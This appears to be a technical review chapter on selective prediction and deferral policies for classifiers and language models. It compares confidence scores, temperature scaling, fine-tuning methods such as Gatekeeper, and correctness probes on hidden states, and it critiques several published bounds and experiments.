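Rabanser and Papernot's theorem is that, leaving aside sampling and shift, the gap is at most the sum of label noise, approximation error (their term for limited capacity) and ranking error. As stated, this bound can fail. With two classes, let η be the true chance of class 1 and η_h the chance that the model's answer is right. They define approximation error as the average of |η_h − η| over the accepted inputs. When the model predicts class 1, η_h equals η, so the difference is zero even if class 1 was a poor choice.

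Suppose a model for a two-class problem answers "class 1" for every input, and each answer has a 30% chance of being right. At 20% coverage, the upper bound on accuracy is 100% and the model's accuracy is 30%, so the gap is 0.7. The label noise is 0.3, because the best classifier would always choose the other class and be wrong 30% of the time. The approximation error is 0, and so is the ranking error, because the model is equally likely to be right on every input. The three terms add up to 0.3, less than half of the gap.

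Both the short proof in the main text and the extended proof in the appendix replace the missing term with the average difference between η_h and actual correctness, which is zero by the definition of η_h. The bound does hold if approximation error means the best possible chance of being right minus the model's chance. In the example, this is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the sum is then exactly 0.7. The terms still overlap, because label noise and the repaired approximation error together equal the whole error rate on the accepted inputs, including errors that a better ranking would have kept out. The five sources are therefore a useful checklist of causes, but the terms can't be read as separate shares of the gap.

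The gap between the accuracy a score achieves and the bound can be split exactly into just two parts. One is the accuracy lost because the score orders the inputs worse than the best possible ordering, which Rabanser and Papernot define as ranking error. The other is the remaining gap between the best ordering's accuracy and the bound, which no score computed from the input can remove.

Suppose the X-ray classifier is always right on half of the scans, and the other half are so ambiguous that it is right on 60% of them and nothing in the images shows which. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the bound at 70% coverage is 100%. The best ordering based on the images accepts all the clear scans first, then enough ambiguous ones to reach 70% coverage, and is right on 62 of every 70 accepted scans, or 88.6%. A score that orders scans at random is right on 80%, which is 20 points below the bound. Ranking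 error accounts for 8.6 of those points, and no score based on the images could remove the other 11.4.

If the labels contain no noise, the second part is zero. The model then always gets a given input right or always gets it wrong, so a perfect score could reach the bound, and the whole gap is ranking error. A weak model makes more mistakes, but a system with a good enough score could in principle still defer them all.

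### When temperature changes the order

Temperature scaling is an exception to the rule about increasing functions, because it rescales the logits, not the confidence score itself. Let g be the distance from the top logit to each of the others. At temperature T, the maximum softmax probability is:

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g/T))

With two classes, the sum has one term, so a larger distance always means higher confidence, and changing T never changes how two inputs rank. With three or more classes, the sum depends on all the distances, and T changes how much each one contributes. The table shows this for two inputs.

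| Temperature | Logits 2, 0, 0 | Logits 3, 1.8, −10 | Deferred first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | the second input |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | the second input |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.65 | the first input |

The first input has two rival classes, each 2 below the top logit. The second has only one serious rival, 1.2 below the top. At temperatures below about 1.15, the second input's rival adds more to the softmax sum than the first input's two rivals combined, so the second input looks less certain. Above that temperature, the two rivals together add more, so the first input looks less certain.

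The two inputs in the table swap order at a single temperature, but they stay swapped at every temperature above it. Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion that reordering affects a vanishingly small subset of inputs therefore doesn't quite follow from their observation that a given pair can swap only at isolated temperatures. The amount of reordering depends on how many pairs have their crossing point between 1 and the temperature the designer ends up using, and few will if that temperature is close to 1.

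A large change in temperature can have a larger effect. As the temperature approaches zero, the maximum softmax probability ranks inputs in the same order as the logit margin. In Heng and Soh's tests, the logit margin ranked CLIP's predictions far better than a close variant of the maximum softmax probability did, so a low enough temperature would probably have helped there. But temperature is usually fitted to maximise the probability of the true labels, not to improve the ranking.

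This helps to explain two findings that seem to conflict. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a study of 523 pretrained image classifiers, found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so temperature has plenty of room to reorder inputs. Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, argued that calibration can make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the methods they tested included some that act during training:

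- mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels
- label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the true class to the others
- a penalty on large logits

These methods change the network's weights, so they can change the order of the scores as much as any other training choice, for better or worse. A method that lowers confidence more on right answers than on wrong ones could improve average calibration and still make the two groups harder to separate by score. Both kinds of method are called "calibration", but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

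Recalibration after training can worsen the ranking too. Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling adjust the logits differently for each class, so they can reorder inputs more freely than a single temperature can. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2024 finding by Le-Coz and colleagues that these methods and histogram binning consistently lower AUROC in selective classification.

### Temperature scaling against methods that reorder

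Rabanser and Papernot compared four methods on CIFAR-100, using a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. The baseline used the maximum softmax probability as its confidence score, and temperature scaling adjusted that score. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training and adds an "abstain" class. The deep ensemble combined five networks. The figures below are from Rabanser's thesis, which contains the same experiment. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

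| Network | Measure | Baseline | Temperature | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Gap area | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap area | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap area | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
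| | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but almost none of the gap. The ensemble was slightly worse calibrated than the rescaled network but reduced the gap by 24%. On the larger networks, the ensemble reduced the gap by 21% and 16%, while temperature scaling changed it by at most 0.001.

Ensembles usually give more correct answers as well as better scores, so their gap may be smaller partly because they have fewer errors to misrank. The comparison is good evidence that reducing the gap requires ranking the cases in a different order. It doesn't show that the new order has to come from hidden states, because ensembles use only final outputs, averaged over five networks.

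The other experiments varied the difficulty of the task. The two-moons dataset is a synthetic problem with two interlocking crescents of points. Adding noise until the crescents overlapped lowered the accuracy–coverage curve, and replacing a linear classifier with a small neural network brought the curve closer to the bound. On CIFAR-10, the gap area grew from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 on the most heavily corrupted ones.

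Rabanser and Papernot tested two language models, the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects). They used the maximum softmax probability for the first token of the answer as the confidence score. The gap was smaller with the larger model, which they attribute to its greater capacity.

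The gap area needs to be corrected for the model's accuracy. For a classifier with accuracy *a*, ordering inputs at random gives a gap area of −*a* ln *a*, which shrinks as an already fairly accurate model improves. The last two columns of the table add the comparison with random ordering.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area with random order | Share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
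| Gemma 3 4B | ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

The larger model's scores ranked its answers no better, relative to random ordering, than the smaller model's did. The larger model's gap was smaller because it made fewer mistakes.

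Splitting the MMLU questions by difficulty made a much bigger difference. With the smaller model, the gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random ordering gives at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest quarter the score did little better than chance, if at all. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to noise in the labels. But they chose the quarters by how much people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that have a clear answer but are hard for models.

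On the same two datasets, temperature scaling again lowered the calibration error but did not change the gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the smaller model reduced both the calibration error and the gap.

### Predicting the model's own mistakes from its features

Rabanser and Papernot also conclude that feature-aware calibrators, which read the network's internal features as well as its outputs, improve the ranking. Their direct evidence is a test of whether a second network can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does:

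1. Train a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images.
2. For each of the remaining images, take the 512 activations in the second-to-last layer and record whether the classifier is right.
3. Train a small network to predict the error from those activations.
4. On test images, compare the squared error of its predictions with the squared error of one minus the maximum softmax probability.

If the small network has a clear advantage, the features contain information about mistakes that the confidence score doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10, the advantage stayed close to its initial level throughout training. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for the ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, the advantage was small only for the ensemble.

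However, squared error depends on both calibration and ranking. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images and gives all of them a confidence of 0.98. A predictor that always outputs an error chance of 0.2 has a squared error lower by 0.18², or about 0.03, even though it doesn't rank the images at all. Temperature scaling should remove most of this kind of advantage, but the advantage on CIFAR-100 grew even with temperature scaling, so some of it probably does reflect ranking. The test also didn't include a small network that reads only the logits. Such a network might have found part of the same information, since Jitkrittum and colleagues' rules gained a lot from the full softmax vector alone.

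### Training the outputs to rank better

If the trouble is that the outputs rank inputs poorly, a designer can retrain the model until they rank well, and keep a policy that reads nothing else. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, do this for cascades with a loss called Gatekeeper. They start with a small model that has already learned its task and fine-tune it to be confident when right and unsure when wrong. For each training example, the loss is:

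- α × (−ln p(y)) if the model's current prediction is right, where p(y) is the probability of the true class
- (1 − α) × KL(p ‖ uniform) if it is wrong

The second expression, ln K minus the entropy, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal across classes. If the X-ray classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.844 and the other two classes 0.114 and 0.042, and pneumonia is right, the first expression is 0.17 before weighting, and reducing it makes the classifier more confident. If pneumonia is wrong, the second expression is 1.10 − 0.52 = 0.58, and reducing it pushes each probability towards a third. For language models, the loss works the same way for each token.

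The loss for wrong predictions doesn't include the true label, so the model learns only to be less confident in them, not what the right answer is. The weight α balances this loss against the one for correct predictions, with lower values putting more emphasis on reducing confidence in errors. After fine-tuning, the policy applies a threshold to the maximum softmax probability or, for generated text, to the average entropy over tokens.

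Rabanser and colleagues tested Gatekeeper on image classifiers, on a cascade from Gemma 2B to Gemma 7B, and on PaliGemma models that answer questions about images and write captions. They measured deferral performance as the area between the cascade's deferral curve and the random deferral curve, divided by the area between the ideal and random curves. This ratio is 0 for random deferral and 1 for a policy that defers exactly the small model's mistakes.

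Low values of α improved deferral performance in all three settings. For language models, performance was reportedly 7 times that of the untuned model on the easier ARC questions and 10 times on the harder ones. Since the measure cannot normally exceed 1, the untuned model had achieved at most about a tenth of the possible gain on the harder questions. Prompting the model to express low confidence when unsure, or to answer "N", didn't reliably help.

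However, the small model's accuracy over all inputs fell as α decreased, and the settings with the best deferral performance tended to have the least accurate small models. High values of α preserved its accuracy, and in some cases raised it slightly, but improved deferral much less.

Better deferral performance can therefore come with a worse system. Suppose the large model is right on 90% of inputs, and compare two small models at a deferral rate of 20%:

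| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| System with random deferral | 82% | 74% |
| System with ideal deferral | 90% | 83.3% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 40% | 60% |
| System accuracy | 85.2% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned model is much better at choosing which inputs to defer, but the system is less accurate because the small model now makes more mistakes than the policy can defer. The difference would be smaller at a higher deferral rate. A designer has to compare whole deferral curves at the rate the system will use, because a ratio like this one doesn't show accuracy before any deferral.

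Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly compared Gatekeeper with a single untuned baseline. They didn't test it against a post-hoc rule trained on the unchanged model's outputs or hidden states, which would have kept the small model's accuracy. No method that builds abstention into training is best in general. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 selective classification methods on 44 datasets and found that the best choice depended on the user's objectives.

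Self-REF, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a separate confidence output instead of reshaping the answer's probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning with confidence tokens to improve routing between models. The designer adds two tokens to the vocabulary, "confident" and "unconfident", and runs the model on labelled questions. The training text pairs right answers with the first token and wrong answers with the second. After fine-tuning, the model writes its answer followed by one of the two tokens. The policy's score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens.

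This takes only one extra token per answer, far fewer than repeated sampling, and the score no longer depends on how many ways the answer can be worded. But the designer needs labelled questions, access to the weights and a round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also change the model's answers, which can make the labels outdated because they record what the model got right beforehand.

Confidence tokens also blur the line between reading outputs and reading hidden states. If w₁ and w₂ are the final layer's weight vectors for the two tokens and h is the last hidden state after the answer, the score is:

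1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ − w₂) · h))

This probability has the same form as a linear probe on the last hidden state, although fine-tuning can also change the hidden state. The policy treats it as an ordinary output probability, but the probability ranks answers along a direction in the hidden state that was trained to predict correctness. The probabilities of the answer's own tokens may not reflect that direction.

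## What is lost between hidden states and a confidence score

A network computes its logits from its last hidden state, and a policy computes its confidence score from the logits. Neither step can add information about whether the answer is right, so a policy that uses the hidden state has at least as much information as one that uses the score. How much more it has depends on the network. A classifier's logits can lose most of the information in the last hidden state, while a language model's full set of logits keeps almost all of it.

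### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Let C be whether the answer is right, H the hidden state and S a score computed from H. The data-processing inequality is:

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; H)

The confidence score S can be calculated from the hidden states H alone, so S can't contain any information about the answer's correctness, C, that H lacks. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) applies the same argument to a model's answer, which can't contain more information about the right answer than the hidden state that produced it.

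We can't tell from the inequality how much information is lost, whether the lost part matters for deferral, or whether a small probe could recover it. The two sides may even be equal, in which case the hidden state has no advantage.

The data processing inequality alone does not justify reading hidden states. The network computes its hidden states from the input, so by the same inequality the input contains at least as much information about correctness as any hidden state. Yet a small probe trained on the raw pixels of X-rays would probably predict an X-ray classifier's errors badly. The network's layers discard information, but they also rearrange what remains into a form that a simple probe can use.

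The guarantee also requires the score to depend only on the hidden state that the probe reads. The average log-probability of a twelve-token answer depends on the last hidden states at twelve positions, so a probe that reads only one of them may have less information than that average does. Self-consistency uses several runs and an ensemble uses several networks, so either score can contain information that no single hidden state has.

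### Directions that a classifier's logits miss

Suppose a two-class classifier has a last hidden state of three numbers, and its two logits are the first two numbers. The hidden states (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) both give logits of 2 and 0, and a confidence of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. Suppose also that inputs producing each state are equally common, and that the classifier is right on 98% of inputs that produce the first state and 60% of those that produce the second. The table compares two policies that each defer half of these inputs.

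| | Policy reads the outputs | Policy reads the third number |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs deferred | A random half | The second kind |
| Selective accuracy | 79% | 98% |
| System accuracy with a perfect expert | 89.5% | 99% |
| Information about correctness | 0 bits | 0.19 bits |

Without any of this information, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.74 bits, so knowing the third number removes about a quarter of it. The two kinds of input produce identical logits, so they can't be separated by recalibration, another score computed from the logits, or a rule trained on the full logit vector.

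The loss would be harmless if the classifier were right on 79% of both kinds, for instance because the third number reflected only the brightness of the image. The information can also be relevant but hard to extract. If the classifier were usually right when two hidden coordinates had the same sign and usually wrong when their signs differed, a linear probe could do no better than chance, but a small nonlinear network could learn the pattern.

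Real classifiers lose directions of the hidden state in the same way. The final layer takes the dot product of the hidden state with each class's weight vector, so moving the hidden state perpendicular to all of these vectors leaves every logit unchanged. These directions form the null space, which has at least D − K dimensions for a classifier with D hidden dimensions and K classes. The ResNet-18 that Rabanser and Papernot trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 activations before its final layer and ten classes, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on its logits. The softmax removes one more direction, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change its output.

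*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the missing directions help to detect novel images. It describes an earlier score, NuSA, which is the length of the part of the hidden state that affects the logits, divided by the length of the whole hidden state. In the example, NuSA is 1 for (2, 0, 0) and 2/√29, or about 0.37, for (2, 0, 5). With an image classifier trained on ImageNet, NuSA separated pictures of textures from ordinary ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.955, higher than any tested score computed from logits or softmax probabilities.

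NuSA did worse on images from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fine differences between species, which are easier to detect with information about individual classes. Their score, ViM, therefore combines class information with a distance computed from the hidden state. It is the hidden state's distance from the subspace in which the training data varies most, multiplied by a constant, plus the energy. Across four sets of novel images, ViM's average AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.866 for the best existing method.

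Detecting novel images is a different task from detecting a classifier's ordinary mistakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on both tasks, using convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four image datasets. Simple scores based on softmax probabilities best detected ordinary misclassifications with both kinds of network. On the convolutional networks, scores based on features became more competitive as the test images differed more from the training data.

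The lost directions may matter little on familiar images, partly because of neural collapse. In a well-trained classifier, the last hidden states of each class tend to gather around a single point, and the weight vectors tend to line up with the differences between these points. If collapse were complete, hidden states would vary only in directions that affect the logits, and the null space would hold no useful information. But collapse often occurs on training images and not on test images, and the hidden state of a novel image can still be far from all the points. Most feature-based scores in this comparison measure distance or shape by a fixed formula, so their weak results on misclassifications don't rule out that a probe trained to predict errors could do better.

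### Why a language model's logits miss less

A language model usually has far more vocabulary tokens than hidden dimensions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and an estimated hidden size of about 4,600. Its logits are therefore 100,277 weighted sums of the same 4,600 or so numbers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains that the logits of a model with d hidden dimensions always lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model that has 64 hidden dimensions. Its logits varied in 64 directions, and the variation in every other direction was smaller by about fourteen orders of magnitude.

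With this many weighted sums, it is possible to work backwards to the hidden state. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show how to do this from probabilities alone. For any two tokens i and j with weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ:

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each ratio gives one linear equation for the hidden state h, so D ratios can determine its D numbers.

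For example, a small model with two hidden dimensions and three tokens might have the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A hidden state of (1.2, −0.5) then gives probabilities of 0.674, 0.123 and 0.203. The hidden state can be recovered from these probabilities, because the natural logarithm of 0.674/0.203 is 1.2 and that of 0.123/0.203 is −0.5.

For a real model, the method depends on several conditions:

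- The differences between the weight vectors must cover all D dimensions. Nazir and colleagues found that some tokens had nearly redundant weight vectors, so they used a random set of D + 100 tokens.
- The D ratios require at least D + 1 log-probabilities, all with enough precision to solve the equations.
- Anyone who doesn't have the weight vectors recovers h only after an unknown linear transformation. A linear probe can still be trained on the result, because its weights can absorb the transformation if the transformation is invertible.
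- The method recovers only the last hidden state at one position, after the network's final normalisation. Normalisation fixes the length of the vector, so the original length is lost, and one common version, LayerNorm, also removes a dimension.

A service that returned enough log-probabilities would therefore give its users nearly all the information in the last hidden state. Most services return few or none. Nazir and colleagues describe how to recover the missing log-probabilities by adding a bias to one token at a time and repeating the query, but doing this for thousands of tokens would cost far more than a deferral policy could save.

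Their experiments also suggest that compressing the probabilities this way loses little. They trained a network to reconstruct a hidden prompt from Llama 2 Chat's output probabilities at a single generation step. With the compressed vector, the network recovered 24% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for an earlier method that used all the log-probabilities. On the base version of Llama 2, the two methods were almost tied, at 27.0% and 26.6%.

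Outputs at other positions contained further information. Exact prompt recovery for Llama 2 Chat rose to 40% with 16 generation steps and to 51% when a network trained on 32 steps was given 64. Although these experiments recovered prompts rather than errors, they show how much information a deferral policy can miss if it uses only one position.

For a language model, little is lost between the last hidden state and the full logits. More is lost by reducing thousands of logits to one number or a short list, and by ignoring earlier layers and other positions. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that a rule trained on token probabilities could do much better than a single score before they added hidden states.

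### How much survives in the top logits

The Apple study *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost at several stages in three vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt as input. The researchers showed the models computer-generated scenes containing three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They also made blurred and noisy copies of each scene.

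They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the image from either the model's hidden states or its logits for the first word of the reply. They kept all versions of an image together in either the training set or the test set, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising scenes. They used the same set of logits for every question, choosing the tokens that reached the highest values in the training data. When the set had only two logits, they were those for "yes" and "no".

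The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first four columns give accuracy, averaged over the possible values of each property. The last two give prediction errors, so lower is better. The object count excludes the object in the question.

| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Noise type | Noise level, error | Object count, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
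| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 1.67 |
| About as many logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

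The top two logits contained almost no information about the object's colour, but 30 to 40 logits contained nearly as much as the best hidden state. Other properties needed more logits. Predicting the number of other objects from logits gave a larger error than predicting it from the hidden state, even with 15 times as many logits as layers.

Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the best hidden state usually came from a middle layer, but that the last one was typically about as good. Most of the information loss therefore occurred after the last hidden state, when they kept only a few logits. Earlier layers did help a probe that was limited to the "yes" and "no" logits. Its accuracy on colour rose from 0.14 to 0.62 when it used estimates of these two logits from every layer instead of only the last.

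The colour result needs some caution. Many questions mentioned the object's colour, so a probe could learn it from the model's representation of the question alone. Properties that the question didn't mention were harder to predict, but probes still predicted them well from about half as many logits as the model had layers.

Access through a commercial service would be more limited. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated a service that reveals only the 20 highest logits for each reply, and set the rest to the lowest visible value. Accuracy on colour fell from 0.85 to 0.48. On ordinary photographs, a probe predicted whether an unmentioned person was present with an accuracy of 0.94 from the best hidden state, but only 0.58 from the 20 visible logits. Chance was 0.50.

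None of these probes predicted whether the model's answer was right. An object's colour helps a deferral policy only if the model makes more mistakes with some colours than with others. Noise is more relevant because the models answered "no" more often as the images became noisier, even when the object was there, so a "no" is less trustworthy for a very noisy image than for a clear one.

Fedzechkina and colleagues' results don't show that the top two logits alone predict noise with high accuracy, although the paper says they do. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the error for noise level was 0.78, against a baseline of 1.00, and the accuracy for noise type was barely above chance. In the other two models, the error was 0.77 and the accuracy about 0.50. A policy based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would therefore miss most of the information about noise. It could recover much of this information without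 hidden states by including all the variants of the two words, such as "Yes" and "NO", which reduced the error for Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.10.

### Right answers behind wrong outputs

Other experiments test correctness more directly by looking for the right answer in the hidden states of models that answer wrongly. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be right.

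Using a probe on hidden states to choose among Mistral-7B-Instruct's sampled answers raised accuracy on trivia, mathematics and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The gains were small on trivia questions that the model usually got right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where it had no preference for the right answer. If a model is asked for Australia's capital and answers Sydney 20 times and Canberra 10 times, a majority vote selects Sydney, but the probe can select Canberra if the hidden states after that answer look more like those of correct answers.

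The probe can recognise a right answer only if the model has already written it in one of the 30 samples. The experiment doesn't show that the hidden state contained "Canberra" when the model was writing "Sydney". Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors.

Researchers trained probes to predict how a model's answers to a trivia question would vary, using only the hidden state behind its ordinary answer. Across four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Self-consistency can't detect these repeated errors, so hidden states helped least where the outputs were also least informative.

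One explanation, from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), is that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, not whether the result is true. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital because it has learned a strong link between the two may use much the same internal process as when it answers correctly. If the right and wrong answers leave similar hidden states, a probe has little basis for telling them apart. Errors without such a link were easier to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93.

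Karim and colleagues tested a simpler kind of error, in which the right answer is in the prompt. In a typical prompt, they assigned "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, added hundreds of filler tokens, and asked for the value of the first key. They repeated "banana" in the filler to encourage mistakes. In a second task, they gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first value.

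Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the right word from the model's hidden state just before it answered. The table shows the probe's accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on trials where the model chose a wrong word from a set of about 50. Chance accuracy was about 2%.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy, all trials | Probe on errors, middle layer | Probe on errors, final layer |
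|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First value | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First value | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

When the model chose the wrong word, its final hidden state often contained enough information to identify the right one. But the two-key prompts had only two main candidates, and the model often chose the wrong one, so the probe may partly have learned to name the less repeated word without detecting that it belonged to the first key. The tasks are also artificial, and Karim and colleagues don't claim that the same process explains errors on ordinary documents.

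The right word may not have been missing from the logits either. If the model's token weight vectors cover all of its hidden dimensions, its full logits contain nearly everything in the final hidden state, including what the probe found. The probe can succeed because it applies different weights to the same numbers. The system loses this information when it keeps only the highest logit or a confidence score based on it.

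### Decodable information and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. The probe learns its own weights from labelled examples, and the rest of the network may not use the direction those weights define. In the example with three hidden numbers, a probe can read the third number perfectly, yet changing it from 0 to 5 has no effect on the classifier's answer.

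Karim and colleagues express this difference with two quantities. The available information is the mutual information between the right answer and the hidden state, and the used information is the mutual information between the right answer and the model's answer. By the data-processing inequality, the information that any probe's output contains about the right answer is a lower limit on the available information. If that output contains more information about the right answer than the model's own answer does, the model must be leaving some of the available information unused. A probe that fails to show this doesn't rule it out, because a better probe might succeed.

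Their measurements don't quite establish the size of this gap. They calculate that the model's choices in the easier two-key test contained at least 0.45 nats of information, and roughly estimate 2.32 nats, out of a possible 3.91, for the probe on error trials. But the model's figure is a lower bound, and proving a gap requires an upper bound. An upper bound can't be calculated from accuracy, because a model that always swapped "apple" and "banana" would get both words wrong even though its answers would always identify the right word. The probe's figure also covers only errors, while the model's covers all trials.

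Testing whether a model uses information requires changing its internal activations and observing the effect. Karim and colleagues did this with activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt it answered correctly and on a matching prompt with more distracting filler, then copied one component's output from the first run into the second. They measured how much this restored of the lead over its competitor that the correct word had lost. Copying attention outputs at one late layer restored 18% of the lost lead in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2b-it. Copying the output of the last feed-forward block made the result worse in both models, but slightly better in a Llama model.

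These results show that late components affect which word the model outputs, but patching replaces a component's whole output, so it can't show whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. A direct test would change the hidden state only along that direction and check whether the answer changed.

A deferral policy can use information that the model doesn't use. The third number in the toy example doesn't affect the classifier's answers, but it identifies the inputs on which those answers are less reliable.

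## Direct comparisons of output scores and hidden states

A correctness probe uses a model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answer is right. In published comparisons, probes often separate right answers from wrong ones better than output scores do. But probes are usually trained on hundreds of labelled answers, and output scores are used without this training. The probes' advantage may therefore come from the labels rather than from extra information in the hidden states.

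### Building a correctness probe

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and store the tokens it generates.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Choose a layer and one or more token positions, and record the hidden states there.
4. Fit a small classifier that turns these hidden states into a probability that the answer is right.
5. Set a threshold on held-out answers, as for any other confidence score.

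The usual classifier is logistic regression, which computes 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) from a hidden state h, with weights w and a constant b learned from the labels. The toy classifier with three hidden numbers was right on 98% of inputs when the third number was 0 and on 60% when it was 5. A logistic regression on the third number learns a weight of −0.70 and a constant of 3.89, so its outputs are 0.98 and 0.60. With any threshold between these values, the toy classifier defers only on inputs where the third number is 5.

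A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred answers can easily overfit. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) first reduces each state from 2,048 numbers to 16 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the states vary most. Other researchers use a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn patterns that a linear probe misses.

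The token position a probe reads determines when the system can defer. With a probe on the last token of the question, the system can defer before the model writes anything, but the probe can't take the answer into account. A probe on the answer's tokens can use the answer, but the model has to generate those tokens first. Designers often try every layer and keep the best one. If they choose it on the test data, the probe looks better than it is. Kazei points out that taking the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best of only four baselines slightly favours the probe even when the hidden states contain no signal.

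*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) also reports several labelling problems in earlier versions of the same work. On a set of school mathematics problems, 60.6% of answers were labelled correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. Many of the original labels therefore reflected whether the model had run out of space. In the same test, Kirin had cut off the probe's input text at the first appearance of the correct number, so the length of the text depended on the label.

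The training and test data also need to contain different questions. If four answers to one question are split between the two sets, the probe can learn to recognise the question instead of detecting errors. Kirin found that a similar leak had inflated results in an earlier paper.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives the outputs and the hidden states the same labelled answers to learn from. It includes four scores:

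| Score | What it reads | What a better ranking than the previous row's suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | One number from the outputs | – |
| Trained calibrator | The same number | The raw score was not consistently higher for more reliable answers |
| Trained head on many logits | Many numbers from the outputs | The raw score left out useful information in the outputs |
| Trained head on hidden states | Activations from one or more layers | The hidden states offer useful information that the other head could not get from the logits |

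The calibrator usually preserves the ranking of the raw scores, so it has little effect on AUROC comparisons. It matters more for the utility measures below, where a probe can beat an overconfident raw score just by being better calibrated.

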